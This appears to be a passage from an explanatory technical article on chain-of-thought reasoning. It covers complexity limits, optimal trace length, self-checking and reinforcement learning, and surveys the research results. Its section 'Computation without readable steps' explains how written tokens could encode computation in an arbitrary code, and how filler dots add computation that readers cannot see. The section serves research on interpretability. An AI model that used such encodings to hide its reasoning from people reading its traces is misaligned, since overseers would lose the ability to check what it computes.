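A model that answers in one pass has to work through the whole chain of permutations within its layers. It can shorten the chain by merging neighbours. The first two permutations combine into 2 5 3 1 4, and the last two into 2 1 5 3 4. Merging those results gives 5 2 4 3 1, which turns ABCDE into EBDCA. Four permutations take two rounds of merging, a thousand take ten and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a long enough list will need more rounds than any fixed number of layers can carry out.

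Some similar problems have a shortcut. To add a list of numbers and find the remainder after division by 7, a transformer can ignore the order and count how often each number appears, which takes a fixed number of layers. Order matters when composing permutations, and for permutations of five objects there is no such shortcut unless a widely believed conjecture is false.

### How many steps are enough

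The conjecture concerns complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. Circuits, which are networks of logic gates, define the three smallest classes in the table. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. In these classes, the number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

| Class | What can solve its problems | Example |
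|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Circuits of fixed depth with AND, OR and NOT gates | Checking that brackets match, up to a fixed level of nesting |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus gates that detect whether most of their inputs are 1 | Parity: is the number of 1s odd? |
| NC¹ | Circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length | Composing permutations of five objects |
| L | A computer whose working memory grows with that logarithm | Finding whether two-way roads connect two towns |
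| NL | The same computer, if it could always guess the right branch | The same question with one-way roads |
| P | An ordinary computer, in time that grows as a fixed power of the input length | Solving systems of linear equations |

Each class contains the ones above it. A transformer without written steps can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. With a fixed number of bits, it can solve only problems in AC⁰ and cannot compute parity on long inputs. Barrington proved in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as most theorists believe but nobody has proved, no transformer of this kind can solve the permutation problem at every length in one pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that even whether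 TC⁰ equals P is open.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what written steps add. If CoT(t) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t written tokens on an input of length n, then, ignoring logarithmic factors:

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. A transformer can also solve these problems, because it can imitate the machine by writing one token per step. The gain from writing t tokens is limited, because a Turing machine can imitate the transformer in about t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input.

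| Written steps | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | About 10 | Only problems in L, a bound that later work tightened to TC⁰ |
| Linear | About 1,000 | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading, including the permutation problem |
| Quadratic | About 1,000,000 | Also the one-way road problem |
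| Polynomial | Any fixed power of 1,000 | Exactly the problems in P |

The step counts for 1,000 tokens leave out constant factors. A linear number of steps is enough for the permutation problem because five objects have only 120 possible orders to track.

A logarithmic number of steps adds little because so few different traces are possible. If the model writes ten tokens and each is 0 or 1, there are 1,024 possible traces. A circuit can test all of them at once and keep the one the transformer would have written. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that such short traces leave a transformer within TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no specific reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. To overcome the limits of one pass, the trace has to grow faster than logarithmically with the size of the problem.

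These results assume idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction gives equal attention to a chosen set of earlier positions and none to the rest, stops a position from attending to itself, and uses a slightly modified form of normalisation. Their upper limits hold with or without these changes. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every earlier position some weight. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues that softmax transformers can also imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how much they write.

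### One token for each gate

Li and colleagues similarly proved that a transformer that writes T tokens can imitate any circuit with T gates, even if it stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Each token records the output of one gate. For example, a circuit might compute NOT x₁ and then AND the result with x₂. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the model first writes 1, the value of NOT x₁. On the next pass, attention retrieves that 1 and x₂, and the network computes 1 AND 1 and writes 1.

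In this proof, the transformer stores the circuit's wiring in its position encodings, the numbers that mark each token's place in the text. The proof therefore allows a different transformer for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof uses a single set of parameters for all lengths, so its transformer is closer to a model that has learned one general method.

Imitating a Turing machine is also slow, because the machine has to move along its tape to reach stored data. A program that takes t steps on an ordinary computer may need about t² tokens. In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) reduced this to t times a power of log t. Sorting a thousand items, for example, takes about 10,000 steps. Leaving out constant factors, that would need about 100 million tokens with the Turing machine method and about 130,000 with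 the new one. For ordinary written tokens, the new method needs a network whose width grows with the input, or one that includes a recurrent layer.

### Whether training finds the method

A proof that suitable parameters exist does not show that training will find them. Li and colleagues tested whether it does by training small transformers on newly generated random problems. One group of models learned to write the running results before answering. Another had to predict the running results at the matching input positions but could not write and reuse them. Both groups received the same information about the intermediate steps, but only the first could do extra serial computation.

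On permutations, the models that could not reuse the running results mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Those that wrote the results down did well. On addition with remainders, which has a parallel shortcut, shallow models without written steps did well at moderate lengths, though written steps helped on longer lists. The theory predicts these results. But a network with only a few layers should be able to compose a short list by merging neighbours, so the failures on permutations probably also reflect how hard that method is to learn.

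Parity shows the difference between what a transformer can represent and what it learns. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven theories of what transformers can do in one pass with the performance of small trained models and large language models. Predictions that a task was hard held up much better than predictions that it was easy. Parity is in TC⁰, so it should be easy by that measure, but the transformers they trained could not fit even the training examples. Altabaa and colleagues attribute this to training rather than to a limit on what the network can represent.

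Parity is hard to learn gradually because changing any single bit changes the answer. With 20 random bits, a model that uses 19 correctly and ignores the last is still right only half the time, so it gets little sign that it is close. If the training text includes the running parity after each bit, every new token depends only on the previous parity and the next bit, which leaves four cases to learn. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) treats this benefit of chain of thought as sample efficiency, meaning that the model needs fewer examples. Li and colleagues found that one layer was enough for parity in their experiments, possibly because they trained models on the running results.

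R1-Zero's reinforcement learning did not supervise intermediate steps. Experiments with supervised steps therefore help explain why worked examples are useful, but they do not show that R1-Zero could discover the steps by itself.

### Why a trace can be too long

The proofs about Turing machines and circuits assume that the model makes no mistakes. If each step might fail, a longer trace has more places to go wrong. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, modelled this with sums. A problem contains T additions, which the model divides equally among N steps. The probability of a correct final answer is:

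A(N) = α · [ (1 − T/C) · (1 − T/(N·M)) ]ᴺ

The first factor inside the brackets is the chance that the model sets up the next step correctly. It falls as the problem grows relative to C, the largest problem that training prepared the model for. The second factor is the chance that the model then calculates the step correctly. M measures how many additions the model can handle in one step, so it is more likely to calculate smaller steps correctly. Every step has to succeed, so the whole bracket is raised to the power N.

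If T = 24, M = 48, C = 2,400 and α = 1, the chance of setting up any one step correctly is 99%.

| Steps | Additions per step | Chance of calculating one step correctly | Chance of a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 12 | 75.0% | 55.1% |
| 4 | 6 | 87.5% | 56.3% |
| 12 | 2 | 95.8% | 53.2% |
| 24 | 1 | 97.9% | 47.4% |

Four steps work best. Going from one step to four makes each calculation much easier, but beyond four, the 1% risk of setting up each additional step wrongly outweighs the benefit of easier calculations. A stronger model, with M = 96, does best with two steps, at 75%. If the original model must do 48 additions, six steps work best. Wu and colleagues prove that, for this formula in general, the best number of steps increases as the task gets harder and decreases as the model gets stronger.

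The small models that Wu and colleagues trained also did best with solutions of intermediate length. On problems with 24 additions, one model scored 96% with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. When the researchers then rewarded it for correct answers, it shifted toward 5-step solutions. In larger models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the best length on hard competition problems fell from 14 steps at 1.5 billion parameters to 4 at 72 billion.

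Wu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified version of reinforcement learning, a model choosing among a few trace lengths settles on the most accurate one, which may be shorter or longer than the traces it started with. R1-Zero's growing responses fit this theory if its early traces were too short, but the theory does not show that they were.

In the formula, the model cannot repair a mistake. Wu and colleagues treat checking and backtracking as more ways to divide up a problem, so a wrong step still makes the answer wrong. A model that reliably caught its own errors could benefit from a much longer trace. How much the optimum applies to reasoning models therefore depends on how well their self-reflection works.

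*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also predicts that more capable models do best with shorter traces. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes errors to the limited capacity of attention, whereas Wu and colleagues attribute them to the difficulty of each step.

### Computation without readable steps

In the permutation example, the model has to pass on which of the 120 orders it has reached, but the proofs don't require it to write "BECAD". It could use 120 ordinary words as a code, with "however" standing for BECAD, and the computation would work just as well. If the conjecture about TC⁰ is true, a transformer that solved lists of every length would have to depend on its written tokens, but a reader might still be unable to learn anything from them.

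For some problems, the intermediate tokens need not carry any information. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained four-layer transformers to decide whether a list contains three numbers whose digits in each position add up to a number ending in 0. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, models that answered immediately scored 66%, close to chance, while models with a row of dots between the question and the answer scored 100%.

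The dots gave the network more positions at which to compute. At each dot, it can add a different pair of items in one layer and look for a matching third item in the next. To check that the dots mattered, Pfau and colleagues froze a trained model except for its last attention layer, then retrained that layer with only some of the dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them.

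On some problems, dots cannot replace written results. Each dot is fixed in advance, so it carries no result from the top layer back to the bottom. Dots let the model do more calculations in parallel but not a longer chain of them, and the model stays within TC⁰ even with polynomially many dots. Dots should therefore not help with long lists of permutations. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that replacing a chain of thought with dots removed its benefit.

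Pfau and colleagues found that models had difficulty learning to use the dots. Models trained only on examples with dots reached about 71% accuracy. They reached 100% only when the training data also included written solutions that listed all the pair sums in a fixed order. The network could compute these sums in parallel. Solutions in which each step depended on earlier results did not teach the models to use the dots.

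Earlier tests found no benefit from filler in GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, but some later models do benefit. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's accuracy at adding two recalled facts from 27.3% to 35.6%. On the same task, DeepSeek V3 improved from 21.1% to 24.1% with 50 dots. Filler before the question did not help, which suggests the models use the extra positions to work on the question.

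Looped transformers, by contrast, can lengthen the chain without writing out steps. They run the same block of layers repeatedly, passing the activations from the top of the block back to the bottom. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) proved that a looped transformer with a few extra layers and a somewhat wider network can reproduce m written steps of an ordinary transformer in m loops. The input ends with m blank positions, and each loop fills in the next one with what the ordinary transformer would have written.

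A looped model can also need fewer passes than one that writes out its steps. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a single layer can compose n permutations in about log₂ n loops, because each loop can merge many neighbouring pairs at once. A thousand permutations would take about ten loops, compared with a thousand written steps if the model wrote out the new order after each permutation.

Training can find solutions of this kind on simple tasks. On sums of 32 three-digit numbers, a one-layer model scored 0% when it used its layer once and 99.6% when it looped the layer 12 times. A model with 12 separate layers scored 100% but had 12 times as many parameters. Saunshi and colleagues also trained language models with up to a billion parameters on ordinary text. A 12-layer model that ran its layers twice averaged 34.3% on mathematics word problems, compared with 29.3% for a 24-layer model, although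 the 24-layer model predicted text better.

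## Does self-checking correct mistakes?

Wu and colleagues' formula for the best trace length leaves out self-correction. Checking can fix a wrong answer, but it can also lead a model to abandon a correct one, so whether it helps depends on which happens more often.

### When a check is worth making

Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability p. Its check rejects a wrong answer with probability d and a right one with probability f. After a rejection, the model tries again and succeeds with probability r. Its final accuracy is:

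p(1 − f) + [pf + (1 − p)d] r

The first term covers right answers that pass the check. The square brackets contain all the rejected answers, right and wrong. Subtracting p gives the change that checking makes:

(1 − p)dr − pf(1 − r)

This is the share of wrong answers repaired minus the share of right answers lost. The table uses r = 0.5 throughout.

| First-try accuracy (p) | Wrong answers rejected (d) | Right answers rejected (f) | Repaired | Lost | Final accuracy |
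|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.0045 | 0.92 |

A check that rejects 30% of all answers, whether right or wrong, lowers accuracy. The check that helps a model with 60% accuracy harms one with 90%, because the 90% model gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so the check has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix. If half of the revised answers are right (r = 0.5), the 90% model breaks even only when its check is nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

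Whether checking helps also depends on how accurate the retry is. If the retry is as accurate as the first attempt, checking helps whenever d is greater than f. Using a single value r for all retries is a simplification. A model tends to fail on problems it finds hard, so a retry after a real error probably succeeds less often than one after a false alarm.

### Asking a model to look again

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that language models prompted to review their own reasoning did not become more accurate without external feedback. Their result predates o1, but reasoning models can have the same problem. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) gave Qwen3-4B up to 4,096 tokens to solve each problem, then asked it to make at least two checks of its answer and change it only if a check failed.

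| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 59.0% | 75.5% | 2.2% | 18.7% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 93.4% | 93.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 76.5% | 72.3% | 5.9% | 1.8% |

The last two columns are shares of all problems, and the last can be calculated from the other three. On MATH-500, many first attempts had run out of tokens, and the check gave the model another 4,096 to finish, so the result is weaker evidence for self-checking than it appears. Raising the initial limit to 8,192 tokens, with no check, gave 76.0% accuracy and used 37% fewer tokens in total.

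On GSM8K, Dip and colleagues found that checking raised accuracy from 15.8% to 52.6% on the 38 attempts that the limit had cut off, but lowered it from 95.7% to 94.6% on the 1,281 that had finished. The worst result was on CommonsenseQA, perhaps because a model cannot test an answer about everyday life by substituting it into an equation.

In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) obtained a much better result from a simpler check. Qwen3-8B answered the 30 problems of AIME 2024, judged each answer right or wrong without further thinking, and started again on those it judged wrong. This raised accuracy from 47% to 60% with a thinking budget of 2,000 tokens, and from 47% to 67% with a budget of 4,000.

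The first of those gains amounts to four problems, and the retries used extra computation. The same model scored 63% without judging when it had a budget of 6,000 tokens. Iacobacci and colleagues call the gain curious because the model discarded its rejected answer and started over. They had also turned off random sampling, so a new attempt should have mostly repeated the old one.

In another version, the model wrote feedback on a rejected answer and then revised the answer. Accuracy stayed at 47% with 2,000 tokens and fell to 40% with 4,000. The model had usually accepted its first answer, so d in the formula was low.

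Prompting tests only the checking a model can already do. Kumar and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) accept that such training can work, but want experiments that distinguish a model that has learned to correct errors from one that has learned to sound reflective.

### Where the habit comes from

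DeepSeek found that R1-Zero used more reflective words as training went on, although the reward had no term for self-checking, so reinforcement learning appeared to have created the habit. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for self-reflection in the base model. They gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 questions from MATH and used both a keyword search and a language model to detect self-reflection in its answers.

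Before any reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced lines such as "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again," and nearly all the other base models in the study produced similar self-reflection. R1-Zero did so more often than DeepSeek-V3-Base on the same questions, but its responses with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without it. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have strengthened a behavior the model had already learned from its training text.

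That starting habit can determine how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of identical training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

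Before training, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked (abandoned a failing approach) much more often than Llama. It also set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often. To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that displayed them, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. This time Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. During reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned Llama came to check and backtrack more, but to set subgoals and work backwards less.

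Priming worked just as well when every example ended in a wrong solution, as long as the examples showed the same habits. Llama's advantage therefore did not come from copying correct answers. Priming it with empty reasoning or placeholder tokens left it at about 30–35%, so extra length alone was not enough either.

Those two controls contained no reasoning, so they were easy to outperform. Gandhi and colleagues used a better control in another experiment. They selected mathematical web pages that were rich in the four habits and others in which the habits were rare, then had a model rewrite both sets in the same question-and-answer format. Each set contained 8.3 million tokens. After further pretraining on the rich set, Llama improved under reinforcement learning about as much as Qwen, but it gained little after further pretraining on the poor set.

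Countdown is close to an ideal case for self-checking. The model can compare each result with the target, so it should reject nearly all wrong answers and few right ones, and it can try another combination with little computation. The experiments show that checking and backtracking help a model learn a task of this kind, but few problems in law or history can be checked so decisively.

### How training can lengthen answers without more checking

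Many readers took the growth of R1-Zero's responses as a sign of deeper reflection. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO can lengthen responses for another reason. In the version that divides by length, each token in rollout i receives a weight of

Aᵢ / |oᵢ|

where |oᵢ| is the rollout's number of tokens. With 4 correct rollouts out of 16, the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58.

| Rollout | Weight per token at 1,000 tokens | Weight per token at 4,000 tokens |
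|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.00173 | +0.00043 |
| Wrong | −0.00058 | −0.00014 |

Training therefore favours shorter answers when they are correct and longer ones when they are wrong. A model that is often wrong can drift towards long answers even if the extra text doesn't correct its mistakes.

The correction, which Liu and colleagues call Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes the division by length. It also removes the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. The advantage becomes:

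Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards

In the same example, each token in a correct rollout now gets +0.75 and each token in a wrong one gets −0.25, regardless of the rollout's length. Under standard GRPO, if only one of 16 rollouts succeeds, its advantage is 3.9 times what each success gets when eight succeed. Under Dr. GRPO, the ratio is 1.9. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the correction stopped wrong answers from growing ever longer without reducing accuracy.

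*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found a similar effect with a form of repeated fine-tuning. A model that learned from both right and wrong responses wrote longer answers than one that learned only from right ones. Using PPO does not always avoid the bias. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in several popular open-source versions of PPO, although PPO's formula does not include it.

It is unclear whether the bias lengthened R1-Zero's own traces. The bias also doesn't overturn every result obtained with GRPO. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared learning from right answers with learning from wrong ones, and found the same trends when it repeated the comparison with Dr. GRPO.

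*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) trained a range of base models directly with reinforcement learning. Most became more accurate and wrote longer responses, but some unstable runs produced models that repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. Researchers therefore have to read the traces to find out what the extra text does.

### How often reflection changes the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied reflection in eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, using 3,427 traces from each model. They used a language model to find every line in a trace that proposed an answer, and counted everything after the first such answer as reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

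The table gives averages over the five sets for five of the models.

| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 7,189 | 3,114 |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0% | 85.0% | 9,465 | 6,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 7,918 | 3,305 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 3,763 | 1,005 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 5,061 | 894 |

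Kang and colleagues conclude that the first answer largely determines the outcome. But the 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because most first answers are already right and a trace may confirm the same answer several times. The share of initial errors removed is a fairer measure. On the easy problems of MATH-500, reflection raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 92.2% to 97.4%, removing two-thirds of its errors. On a set of olympiad problems, it raised accuracy from 72.7% to 80.3%, removing 28% of errors. On AIME 2024, a hard contest, it raised accuracy from 81.7% to 82.1%, removing only 2% of errors.

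Errors in extracting answers may have inflated some of these gains. Human checkers accepted about 94% of the answers the language model extracted. If the model sometimes mistook an intermediate result for a first answer, the real answer that followed would look like a correction.

One experiment supports the view that reflection does some good. It stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking as soon as a small detector found a candidate answer, which cut tokens by 30% but also lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. On MATH-500, the error rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. The detector may have stopped some traces too soon, but the 3.8-point drop in average accuracy is close to the 3.5 points that Kang and colleagues had attributed to reflection by counting.

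Their definition also leaves out any mistake that the model corrects before proposing an answer. In the invented rectangle trace, the model corrects the width before it mentions an area, so Kang and colleagues' method would probably record 40 as a correct first answer and the last check as a confirmation.

### Are changes of course "aha moments"?

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro looked for changes of course anywhere in a trace. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO, saved copies along the way and collected more than a million traces on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. A trace counted as containing a shift only if it had a cue such as "wait" and GPT-4o judged that the model had then materially revised its approach.

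Shifts appeared in 6.3% of traces. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, traces with a shift were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the rest. Most of that gap comes from pooling the three tasks, because more than four-fifths of the shifts occurred on Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift.

On mathematics alone, traces with a shift were correct 14.4% of the time, compared with 32.7% for traces without one. The gap shrank to about 8 percentage points when d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem. On crosswords, traces with a shift were correct more often (20.1% against 9.6%), but the difference was not statistically significant when they again compared attempts at the same problem.

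Even the adjusted gap on mathematics doesn't show that changing course does harm. Changing course makes most sense when an attempt is going badly, and such attempts would tend to fail anyway. The data do rule out the idea that a change of course usually signals a successful insight.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro used a stricter test. They counted an "aha moment" only when earlier versions of the model had nearly always failed a problem and had rarely shifted while attempting it, and a later version did better on that problem in traces with a shift. Even with fairly loose thresholds and the most random sampling, only 92 of 16,000 combinations of mathematics problem and training stage qualified. The average gain in those cases was 1.2 points, and the margin of error included zero.

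These models were weak and had few tokens to think with. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved only from 31% to 35% on MATH-500 during training, and the mathematics prompt set a limit of 750 tokens. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1. Their tables show shifts in about 5% of its mathematics traces, though their main text gives 0.25% or less. But R1 scored only about 54% on MATH-500 in their tests, while Kang and colleagues measured 98.4% for its 2025 update, which used more than 4,000 tokens per problem. The study therefore probably provides little evidence about how R1 behaves when it can think at length.

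The detector also misses checks that the model doesn't put into words. Late in Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A count of cue words would have shown less self-checking, although the model was still searching.

Telling a model to reconsider its answer can correct mistakes, but whether it improves accuracy overall depends on the model. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro asked Qwen2.5-1.5B each mathematics question again with an instruction to reconsider, its accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 50,600 attempts went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. The same instruction raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 6 points but lowered Llama 3.1-8B's by 4.

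*AhaPro*, a picture-puzzle benchmark published in November 2026 to study such moments, still cites d'Aliberti and Ribeiro for the view that shifts in reasoning do not necessarily improve performance.

### What a model learns from reflective examples

Reflection could still be valuable in training even if it seldom changes an answer. To test this, Kang and colleagues took correct traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six training sets by cutting the traces after the first proposed answer, after the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set. Every set had 28 million tokens, so the one with the most reflection covered 3,405 questions and the one with the least covered 6,754.

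The models trained on more reflection did better even though their training data had half as many questions. With traces from Qwen3-8B, the longest version beat the shortest by 4.05 points on average, of which 3.75 came from better first answers and 0.3 from later corrections. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points, of which 1.15 came from later corrections. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective traces show a model several ways to solve the same problem. They did not test that explanation against others, such as the benefit of training on more text about each question.

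They also varied the share of training traces in which the model corrected a wrong answer, from none to all. This made no consistent difference to accuracy or to the chance of correcting a wrong answer. The result need not contradict Gandhi and colleagues, because even the traces without a corrected answer contained many checks that confirmed a right one, and a model could learn the habit of checking from either kind of trace.

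*Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) also supports such training. It taught small Llama models to mark points in a Countdown solution where they should go back. These models did considerably better than models with ordinary fine-tuning, even when they were not allowed to backtrack while answering, and better still when they were allowed one step back. Learning to recognise bad positions apparently helped the models avoid them.

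Reinforcement learning also seems to improve models mainly by making their first answers more accurate. Kang and colleagues compared two open models before and after this training. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 in the 32-billion-parameter one, while the gain from later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Their method counts corrections made before the first answer as part of first-answer accuracy, so some of the rise may come from better self-checking.

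## Does reinforcement learning teach new reasoning?

Kang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's first answers more accurate. The model may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may more often write good solutions that its base model wrote occasionally. Most comparisons of open models suggest that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing solutions more frequent. In experiments with controlled training data, it has also extended what a model can do, though under fairly narrow conditions.

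### Counting attempts

To tell these apart, researchers compare the two models' pass@k. For a problem that a model solves with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that k attempts do not all fail. In practice p is unknown, so researchers sample n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all wrong. The score for a test is the average over its problems.

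Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. The base model solves A in 20% of attempts and B in 2%. After training, the model solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts (k) | Base model on A | Base model on B | Base model's average | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 83% | 15% | 49% | 50% |
| 16 | 97% | 28% | 62% | 50% |
| 64 | 100% | 73% | 86% | 50% |
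| 256 | 100% | 99% | Nearly 100% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model does four times as well as the base model, but with nine or more attempts, the base model does better. Training made the model solve A reliably but lose the ability to solve B.

No experiment can show that a success rate is exactly zero. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has about a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. A language model also assigns some probability to almost any text, so "beyond the base model" can only mean beyond what the base model produces in a practical number of attempts.

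### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found crossings like this one in real models. For mathematics, they mainly compared Llama 3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with versions trained by GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They allowed up to 128 attempts per problem on most of their six tests, and up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and one other contest.

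The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then usually overtook them. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Programming and visual mathematics gave similar results.

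Longer training widened the gap. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The pattern was less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH-500 at 256 attempts (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). The base model's score left so little room for improvement that this test could hardly have shown new ability.

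Yue and colleagues also asked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

Here x is the problem and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the solution. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the base model's own more predictable solutions. This supports the view that the base model could already produce them, but the test covered only two problems. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so one decisive step with a probability of one in 10,000 would raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by less than 1%.

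Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on R1's reasoning traces, scored well above its base model at every number of attempts tested. Imitating a stronger model can evidently teach a smaller one solutions that it would rarely or never find on its own.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of solving any given problem at least once in 1,024 tries. A high pass@1024 on AIME is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of reasoning.

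To check whether base models were reaching correct answers by guessing, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and 24 had at least one correct derivation. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model sometimes got right without writing any steps, which left 18. The base model solved seven of these with low accuracy. Five of the seven had a sound derivation, one did not, and one was ambiguous. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of the base models' successes, though the AIME check is very small. Guessing is an even less likely explanation in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

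### New solutions that an average can hide

*ProRL* (2025) is the best-known case for training much longer. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the argument that, given unfamiliar kinds of problem and enough time, reinforcement learning can find and reinforce solutions that are new to the model. The falling scores in the table above do not refute this, because they come from repeated training on the same problems, not long training on new tasks. With 128 problems per step, 450 steps take the model through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times.

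*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports evidence on both sides. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times on each. The study also found that sustained training added a modest gain in reasoning, on top of a much larger gain from learning the expected format.

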